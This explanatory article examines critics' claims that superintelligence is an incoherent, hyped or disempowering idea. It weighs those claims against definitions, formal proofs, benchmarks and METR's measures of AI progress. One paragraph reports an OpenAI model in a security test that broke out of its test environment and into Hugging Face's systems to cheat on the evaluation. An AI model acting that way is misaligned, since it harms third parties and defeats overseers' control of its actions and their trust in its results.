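# Is superintelligence a disempowering myth? The debate over AI hype and human inferiority

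## What superintelligence means and what the charge of "myth" claims

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from proving theorems to negotiating. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, some as a promise and others as a danger, and company executives now use the word publicly to describe where their products are heading. Since about 2016, some critics have called it a myth. Most of them argue that the idea is mistaken and that talk of it exaggerates what machines do, strengthens the companies that build them and leads ordinary people to think less of themselves. Their opponents answer that such AI is possible and perhaps near, and that dismissing it would leave people powerless.

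### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, not from rules written by a programmer. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a huge set of examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take in text or images and return text, computer code or pictures. An AI agent is a model that can also act to reach a goal a person gives it. It takes a step, such as searching the web or running code, then uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it finishes or gets stuck.

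Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score shows that a model does well on those tasks. How much more it shows depends on who chose the tasks, and the party promoting the score often chose them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes performance as "only as general as the task set".

A machine is superhuman on a task when it beats the best humans at that task, which does not imply that it can beat them at any other. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that a pocket calculator would qualify as superintelligent if beating people at something were enough. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences of this kind, as Erler and Müller (2025)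 note in *AI as IA*, but "superhuman at chess" is the safer phrase because it names the task.

Even on a single task, the label "superhuman" can mislead. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* separates how well a system performs from how much effort it spends, since a system can outperform people while being very inefficient. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of puzzles where the average paid online worker scored about 64%, but it had to write as much text as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace*, at a cost well above most people's annual salary.

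Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map". Much of the difficulty is in defining "humans" and "most". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, mean the median human. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the term AGI when they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines that could do most professions as well as "a typical human", but one expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that humans are general at all.

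Whether AGI already exists depends on how it is defined. A commentary in *Nature* declared in early 2026 that it does, because language models show enough breadth and depth by the standard people apply to one another. Salvaggio (2026) reports and disputes this argument in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

### The main definitions and what they leave out

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and very strict definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, "all" rules out a machine that falls short in even one intellectual activity. Good's argument relied on the word because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design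 a better machine than people can, and that machine could presumably design a better one still, in a loop now known as recursive self-improvement. The definition compares the machine only with individual people, so it leaves open whether the machine could outdo a laboratory or a government.

Most later writers argue with Bostrom's definition, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows for a few gaps, and "greatly" rules out a system that is only slightly better than people. Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would have conscious experience. The definition also leaves open, perhaps less deliberately, which humans are meant. In another passage, which AI Myths quotes, Bostrom compares it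 with "the best current human minds". The survey by Müller and Bostrom used yet another test, machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions", which is stricter about which humans must be surpassed but requires less breadth.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI, not superintelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Good's and Bostrom's definitions, this one includes autonomy. It also counts only work that has a market price, so it leaves out bringing up a child or keeping a friend unless somebody pays for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the charter leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The company's later statements do not clarify the definition. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned of a future in which a handful of companies control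 superintelligence, but he defined neither superintelligence nor AGI.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets a lower bar than Good or Bostrom in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, calling an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". This definition doesn't require superiority in virtually all domains, include a price test or specify how vast the array must be. The looseness suits Bengio's discussion of danger, because an AI good enough at hacking, persuasion and planning could do great harm while remaining hopeless at other things. But a system could be superhuman in Bengio's sense and nowhere near superintelligent in Bostrom's, and much public argument treats the two as the same.

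Genewein and colleagues give one of the more demanding definitions, comparing superintelligence with organisations rather than individuals. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people perform better with better tools, so "human level" would otherwise keep changing. Without this limit, people could in the extreme case match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

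The same report borrows a mathematical yardstick from two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In their formula the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate, V is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no procedure finds K for every task. Its use is to give a precise meaning to "more intelligent overall", on a scale where the human level is one point among others. Whether a scale like that captures what people mean by intelligence is a separate matter, and a disputed one.

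None of these definitions requires a machine to feel or to understand itself. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor objects to this omission and contrasts the definitions with an older ambition, still found in IBM's description of "strong AI", to build a self-aware machine equal to a human mind.

### AI at the end of 2026

More than a billion people use AI. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's larger projects. AI translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. It found nearly a thousand security holes in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. It also produced proofs of long-standing problems in mathematics. Some of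 this work was very expensive, though the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

The same systems still fail at some things that people find easy. Genewein and colleagues say that AI abilities may be "jagged", far above human level in some areas and below it in others. They judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. Many people would dispute the judgement about AGI, as the *Nature* commentary did. Superintelligence is easier to rule out, because Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, and no existing system does.

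### Who calls it a myth, and in what sense

In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given in Zagreb on 29 October and subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out six premises behind Bostrom's argument in order to attack it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly's main complaint, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), was that intelligence is not a single quantity. Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argued that nobody knew how to give machines the everyday guesswork people use to explain what they see. In May 2024 the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that the word "superhuman" devalues being human. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, rejected the concept of a general machine intelligence in a white paper introduced by the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This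 Paper* (2024), and again in research that Georgia Tech publicised in 2025. In December 2025 O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* treated the whole subject as a matter of power. The computer scientist Cal Newport joined the critics in 2026.

These people all use the word "myth", but their claims differ. In everyday speech a myth is a false belief, like the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. Kelly comes close to this sense but is more careful than his title suggests. He says the assumptions behind superhuman AI "might be true in the future" and objects that no evidence supported them in 2017. Calling a belief unsupported is a weaker charge than calling it false, and new evidence could make the charge out of date.

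"Myth" can also mean an incoherent concept, one that nobody can define precisely. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, and Mueller makes the same kind of objection to general intelligence. If the phrase has no meaning, nobody can say that superintelligence is close, a century away, or improbable. A writer who calls the idea both meaningless and unlikely has to drop one of the claims or explain which version of the idea each one is about.

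Anthropologists and historians of religion use "myth" in another sense, for a shared story that gives a community its purpose or lends authority to those who tell it. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares talk of an AI apocalypse to millennialism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different. "Myth" can also just mean a story that serves somebody's interests. O'Sullivan means both, writing of tech "prophets" and calling the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes AGI as "a vague signifier" that executives and investors promote. It opens with the investor Masayoshi Son promising superintelligence and a "golden age" at the January 2025 announcement of an AI infrastructure project.

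A story can be true even if it inspires a movement or enriches the people who tell it. When a company's own assurance is the only evidence that superintelligence is near, the company's stake is a good reason to discount that assurance, but the stake is irrelevant when there is other evidence. O'Sullivan partly concedes this, granting that Bostrom's concept has merits and locating the problem in what happens to it once it enters politics and business.

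### Four separate claims

The charge of "myth" combines four claims. The first is that the idea of superintelligence is false, either because the concept makes no sense or because superintelligence will never exist. The second is that the idea is hyped, with people spreading it to their own advantage by claiming more than their evidence supports. The third is that it is disempowering because it takes away people's ability, or their sense that they are able, to influence decisions that affect them. The fourth is that it is belittling because it leads people to believe that they, or humans in general, are worth less or can do less than machines.

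Each claim requires a different kind of evidence. The first depends on what minds and machines can do, which an opinion poll can't settle. Establishing hype requires comparing what a speaker said with the evidence the speaker had at the time. Disempowerment, if it is happening, would show in how voters, workers and legislators behave and in what they think they can change. Psychologists can measure whether people rate themselves lower after a comparison with AI. Critics often present the four claims together, but they can be made separately. Vallor, recalling an exchange with Bengio, writes that "our disagreement was not about the capabilities of machine learning models at all".

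Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2041, after company heads have spent fifteen years telling the people of some country that nothing could stop it. Voters there concluded that their opinion made no difference and stopped asking candidates about AI, and their parliament never voted on who might build such a system or on what terms. Belief in the prediction disempowered them even though it was correct. A company head who announced in 2027, without evidence, that the breakthrough was months away was also hyping, whatever happened in 2041.

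Suppose that superintelligence never arrives, but that in a second country the prospect of it alarmed legislators enough to require outside tests of any AI system before a hospital or a power grid could rely on it. The tests caught faults even in quite ordinary software. The belief that superintelligence was coming was false, but it gave people more say over their machines than they would otherwise have had. Their children may still have grown up convinced that a computer would soon outdo them at whatever they were good at.

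## Whether superintelligence is an incoherent or impossible idea

In a 2017 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly listed five assumptions that he thought believers in superintelligence take for granted: that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate, that engineers will make it general-purpose like the human mind, that they can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could then solve most of humanity's problems. The rate of progress mainly affects when superintelligence might arrive, but the other assumptions, and above all Kelly's view of what intelligence is, bear on whether the idea makes sense at all.

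### Ranking minds without a single scale

Kelly complains that technical people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that runs from a small animal through a genius to a "super-loud" machine. Zoologists know of no such scale, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel that remembers where it buried several thousand acorns beats every human at that task. Kelly thinks a mind is a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale. He expects AI to produce new bundles that differ from the human one without being above it, so he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless.

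He may well be right that no single line exists, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An example with three invented agents, scored out of ten on four abilities, shows why.

| Agent | Proving theorems | Negotiating | Reading images | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Cam | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Ada beats Ben in every column, so Ada ranks above Ben whatever weight each ability gets. The columns don't have to share a unit, as long as a higher number within a column means better. The order of Ben and Cam depends on the weights. A plain average puts Cam ahead, 5.75 to 5.5, but if image-reading counts twice, Ben leads by 5.8 to 5. A particular job can still settle which of them ranks higher. For example, an employer who needs only proofs and plans should hire Cam, who is better than Ben at both.

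Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes a relation like Ada's to Ben, with a wide margin and a few exceptions allowed. The definition is meaningful even if no pair of minds satisfies it. Kelly could answer that such a lead would be extremely rare. If abilities were as unrelated as coin tosses, one mind would have a one in sixteen chance of beating another at all four abilities, and less than a one in a million chance of beating it at all twenty if there were twenty.

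People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the other parts, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a number called g. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless but makes an exception for g. He compares it to horsepower, a real quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison supports the idea of superintelligence a little, since a buyer can know that one car has more horsepower than another without understanding either engine. But g describes how scores vary together among people, and machines' scores may not vary together in the same way. A better reason to think a machine could outperform people at everything is that engineers can keep working on whichever ability lags behind.

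Kelly backs away from "meaningless" by the end of the essay, where he grants that the probability of some kind of AI singularity is above zero. He compares such a singularity to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern policy.

### Trade-offs, silicon and ceilings

Kelly bases his case against general-purpose AI on the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, none of them very well, and after two centuries of industry no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task that person can do. These trade-offs are real, but they limit what a designer can do with fixed resources. A data centre can draw millions of times the power of a human brain, so a general system could lose to specialised programs at every task and still beat people at all of them. It could also use those programs as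 tools, as an accountant uses a calculator. Kelly expected hundreds of new kinds of mind, none of them general-purpose. The leading models of 2026 are patchy, but a single one can translate a contract, write software and prove a theorem, which makes it more general than he foresaw.

Kelly also doubts that silicon can reproduce human thought. The Church–Turing hypothesis holds, roughly, that all computers above a modest threshold can carry out the same computations, and believers in superintelligence infer that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Kelly points out that this equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time. A silicon copy of a brain might run too slowly to be useful, and he thinks that only something like living tissue will produce very human-like thought in real time. Even if he is right, the main definitions of superintelligence are based on performance, and a machine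 could perform well without thinking as people do. Kelly's own example of flight illustrates this. Engineers built aircraft with fixed wings and propellers, a method no animal uses, and these soon flew faster than birds.

Kelly argues that temperature, space and speed all have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too, and people might already be near it. But superintelligence is possible even with a limit, as long as the limit is some way above the best humans. In chess and Go, where anyone can check the results, machines went well past the human champions. It is harder to say whether there is as much room above people in negotiation or scientific judgement, because nobody has a comparable test.

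### Objections to the danger rather than the idea

Critics also raise objections about what a superintelligence would do, which leave open whether one could exist. Milton Mueller objects on both grounds. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, presents his argument as a diagnosis of three related fallacies behind fears of AGI. The first is that a machine's abilities could be unlimited in generality. The second is that machines have human motives such as self-preservation. The third is that calculation confers enormous power, so that whoever computes best can control everything else.

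Of these objections, only the one about generality bears on whether superintelligence could exist. It largely doesn't apply to Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority only in virtually all domains that interest people, a long but limited list. A machine with no motives of its own could still outperform people at every task they set it. So could a machine that calculated superbly but had little power because it lacked money, hands or permission.

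Kelly's last objection resembles Mueller's about calculation. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. Someone has to run experiments, which can't go faster than the cells' own biology allows. If physicists were 1,000 times smarter, he writes, they would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is a strong argument against instant breakthroughs. But human researchers have to wait for the same cells and colliders, so a machine that chose better experiments would still be ahead of them. Kelly also accepts that AI will speed up science considerably.

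The same mixture appears in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay by Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI. Kaplan objects to the concept because he considers intelligence "a subjective judgment", more like beauty or virtue than something people can calculate. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial and musical ones, and he thinks comparing machines with people is futile. He adds that a machine that passes the bar exam may still be unfit to practise law.

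The remark about the bar exam is a sound warning about one test. In response to the larger claim, a reader commenting under the essay asked whether Kaplan denies that AI is getting more capable at programming, writing and mathematics. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can instead compare performance on named tasks, and for some of these, such as proving a theorem, success is not a matter of taste. Kaplan's comparison is stronger for tact, moral judgement or a sense of what is funny, because people have no agreed way to score them. "Virtually all domains" is vague about such abilities, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a machine had met that standard.

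Kaplan's remaining arguments are about danger. He responds to the fear of runaway self-improvement by pointing out that every process reaches a limit. However much he improves a web browser, it will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. That limit still leaves room for large improvements, since the browser in his example first becomes a hundred times faster. He also argues that a superintelligent AI would "sit there waiting for some input from us", which assumes for the sake of argument that somebody could build one.

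Kaplan cites an incident at OpenAI as confirmation that AI has no goals of its own. As part of a security test, the company had switched off a model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. The model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to cheat on the evaluation. Then it finished the task and reported its results. A reader worried about AI would notice that the model broke into another company while pursuing the goal it had been given, but neither reading shows whether a superintelligence can exist.

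### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) went further than any of these critics by offering a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle. But they claim that nobody can build such a machine through machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

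They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples from a perfect record of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

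Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours a person might show. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The extra margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If people might show ten of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing works 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

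The theorem states that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For situations of 100 digits, n² comes to 10,000 steps, whereas 2ⁿ, a typical rate of growth for an intractable problem, comes to about 10³⁰. (The result relies on the usual assumption, unproved but widely held, that the problems computer scientists call NP-hard have no fast solution.)

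The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs, each paired with a yes or no, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it many times on the puzzle's samples, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one. A perfect program must exist if the best one beats chance, and does not exist otherwise. The solver could then solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

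Van Rooij and her co-authors infer from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", human-like in casual tests but wrong in exponentially many situations, and that nobody is justified in calling AGI inevitable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argued that the problem with van Rooij and colleagues' proof is the data it allows. They describe the problem in words using examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. This includes the artificial sources in Perfect-vs-Chance, a puzzle they themselves say has "no special connection to human cognition". A method could learn human behaviour quickly and fail completely on the puzzle. The proof therefore establishes that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists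 already knew, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn from people.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof must contain an error by replacing human-like intelligence with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known photo collection. Each step of the proof still applies, yet a neural network learned to classify those pictures well in 2012. The same steps would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

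Machine learning works in practice because real data have structure and designers choose methods that suit it. For example, photographs contain edges and objects made of parts, and human chess moves obey the rules of chess. The network that mastered ImageNet had an inductive bias, meaning that its design favoured the kinds of patterns found in photographs. To repair the theorem, somebody would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the hard cases.

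Guerzhoy considers one way to attempt this. People can carry out algorithms, some as scrambled as a secret code, so human behaviour might include examples that no machine could learn from. But people usually need pen and paper for such work, and if the data include their written steps, learning gets much easier. If the data leave out the steps or the secret key, learning may well be impossible, but then the problem is no longer interesting. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and agrees that no proof makes AGI inevitable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, uses this case as an example of how formal language can help expose flaws in a purported proof.

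Even a repaired theorem would apply only partly to superintelligence. Ingenia's program has to do what people do, but a superintelligence would have to do better than people, and it can learn to do some of this without copying anybody. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, and a theorem-proving system can improve by submitting attempts to software that checks them. The resulting games and proofs may look nothing like human ones.

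### The case for possibility

In Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski set out one of the clearest short statements of the case for superintelligence, in six premises. Thinking minds exist. The brain is ordinary matter, so someone with enough knowledge and technology could reproduce its workings in electronics. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers can still become far smaller and faster. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics. Whatever else it wanted, it would want to improve itself repeatedly.

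Cegłowski's doubts grow as he goes through the six premises. He mentions that the physicist Roger Penrose thinks something extra happens in the brain at the quantum level, and that religious people may think a brain needs a soul, but he expects most of his audience to accept that the mind arises from ordinary physics. He assumes that intelligence has a natural limit but says nobody knows how to find it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. Economics or politics could stop computers from improving decades before physics does. To give his talk, he had to be born, grow up and go to university, and an AI that redesigned itself at electronic speed would somehow have to avoid relearning everything at that human pace. He mostly teases the premise about self-improvement, calling it "the most unabashedly American" of the six.

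The last two premises concern how suddenly superintelligence might arrive and what it might do, so someone could reject both and still think it possible. The claim that it could exist needs only the earlier premises, and the weakest of these concerns how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Cegłowski's own example is the cheetah. A person who met one before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle does, and evolution could never have produced one directly. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which seldom means maximising any one ability. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and grow from what its owner eats, while a computer has none of these constraints.

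Copying and speed strengthen the case, because they would help even if engineers never built a machine cleverer than a good human researcher. A copy of a trained program starts with everything the original learned, which partly answers Cegłowski's point about schooling. If ten thousand copies each worked at fifty times human speed, and divided the work as well as a human organisation does, they would finish a ten-year project in about ten weeks. Together they would meet even the demanding definition in the Google DeepMind report, at least for that project, even if no single copy were a genius.

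Kelly's point about experiments lowers the figure. If five of the ten years were spent waiting for cells to grow, the copies would still need a little over five years, so working fifty times as fast would only about halve the total. The advantage would be greatest in mathematics and software, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments, and smallest in fields like the study of ageing. Greater speed also wouldn't give a mind an ability it lacks.

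Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The physical argument does leave open what resources building a superintelligence would take. But it is stronger than the argument for flying pigs, because human minds exist and machines already surpass them at a growing number of tasks.

### A mathematician that miscounts mugs

In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported how 18 recent models did on questions that most people can answer. (The lead author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Kevin Kelly.) One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many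 of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

The test contains 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score credits a group only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five models averaged 86% on that score, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, so if its mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have scored only about 70% on the stricter measure. Instead, its mistakes fell mostly on the same few questions each time.

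Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by 3 on vision tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of picture questions, looks for the same kind of gap. It keeps only questions that three people independently answered correctly and looks for ones that are hard for current models.

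The people in *Humanity's First Exam* also made mistakes. Working with pen and paper, individual raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four raters solved. Nobody measured the raters' consistency, but if each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get four in a row right only 68% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong.

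People and models find very different tasks hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Kevin Kelly's essay would lead one to expect this kind of result, which is a reason not to assume that g applies to machines as it does to people.

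So a 2026 model is neither more nor less intelligent than a person overall. The model compares to the person roughly as Cam compares to Ben, and anyone who ranks them has to decide how much weight to give proofs relative to pictures. For a particular job, it is often possible to say which is better. A mathematician who wants a lemma proved may do better with the model than with a colleague, while a warehouse that wants boxes counted from photographs should check the model's work.

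An AI system would be superintelligent only if its comparison with humans no longer depended on how different abilities are weighted, and nothing in the concept rules that out. The vision gap is an engineering problem of unknown difficulty, and it has been shrinking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got full marks on 31% of the vision groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got full marks on 62%.

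## Whether superintelligence is near

Superintelligence could be possible and still be centuries away. People who expect it soon usually predict a chain of events. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides this chain into three parts. Recursive self-improvement would come first, with AI taking over most AI research within a few years. Superintelligence would follow quickly as AI sped up its own progress. It would then transform how people live faster than electricity and the internet did, which took decades, and might compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

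Any of these predictions could fail even if the one before it came true. AI could automate AI research and then run short of improvements worth finding. A superintelligence could run in a data centre for years while work in courts and on building sites carried on much as before. Each prediction therefore needs its own evidence. Self-improvement should show up in the records of AI laboratories, and transformation should show up in the economy. Superintelligence requires AI to overtake people at everything, including work that nobody can mark right or wrong.

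### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

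P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P is the chance that the agent succeeds, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If h were 16 hours and β were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour one.

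GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like new hires, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what someone who knows the project well does in a day.

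According to Williams, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. The second figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

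The trend has held up better under scrutiny than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

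The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same advance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models are now well past that easier range, so it distorts the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

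### Two more years of doubling

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is therefore a cautious starting point for the best models. Two more years of growth from there would give these results.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 6 | 64 times | 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work |
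| Seven months | About 3.4 | About 11 times | About 172 hours, or about a month of full-time work |

For the faster result, the gains from reasoning models would have to continue at the rate of the past two years. Companies would need to keep finding computing power, along with practice tasks that take a person weeks or months but have results that can be checked. If computing power grew more slowly, AI would have to make up the difference by helping with the research. The slower result requires only that progress return to its long-run pace, even if the recent burst turns out to be a one-off gain from a new training method. Progress could also be slower than either trend projects.

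Neither result would amount to superintelligence. A model with an even chance of finishing a six-month software project would be extremely useful, but it is being compared with a competent professional, not the best one, and only on software and similar work. Forecasters also have to guess what horizon would be enough to replace programmers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relied on METR's measure for its early estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that single judgement brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond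 to a fully automated programmer and had begun to prefer other methods (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Time horizons measure how capable models are, but not whether AI is helping to build its successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated the latter at Anthropic. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

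METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index combining scores from many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it.

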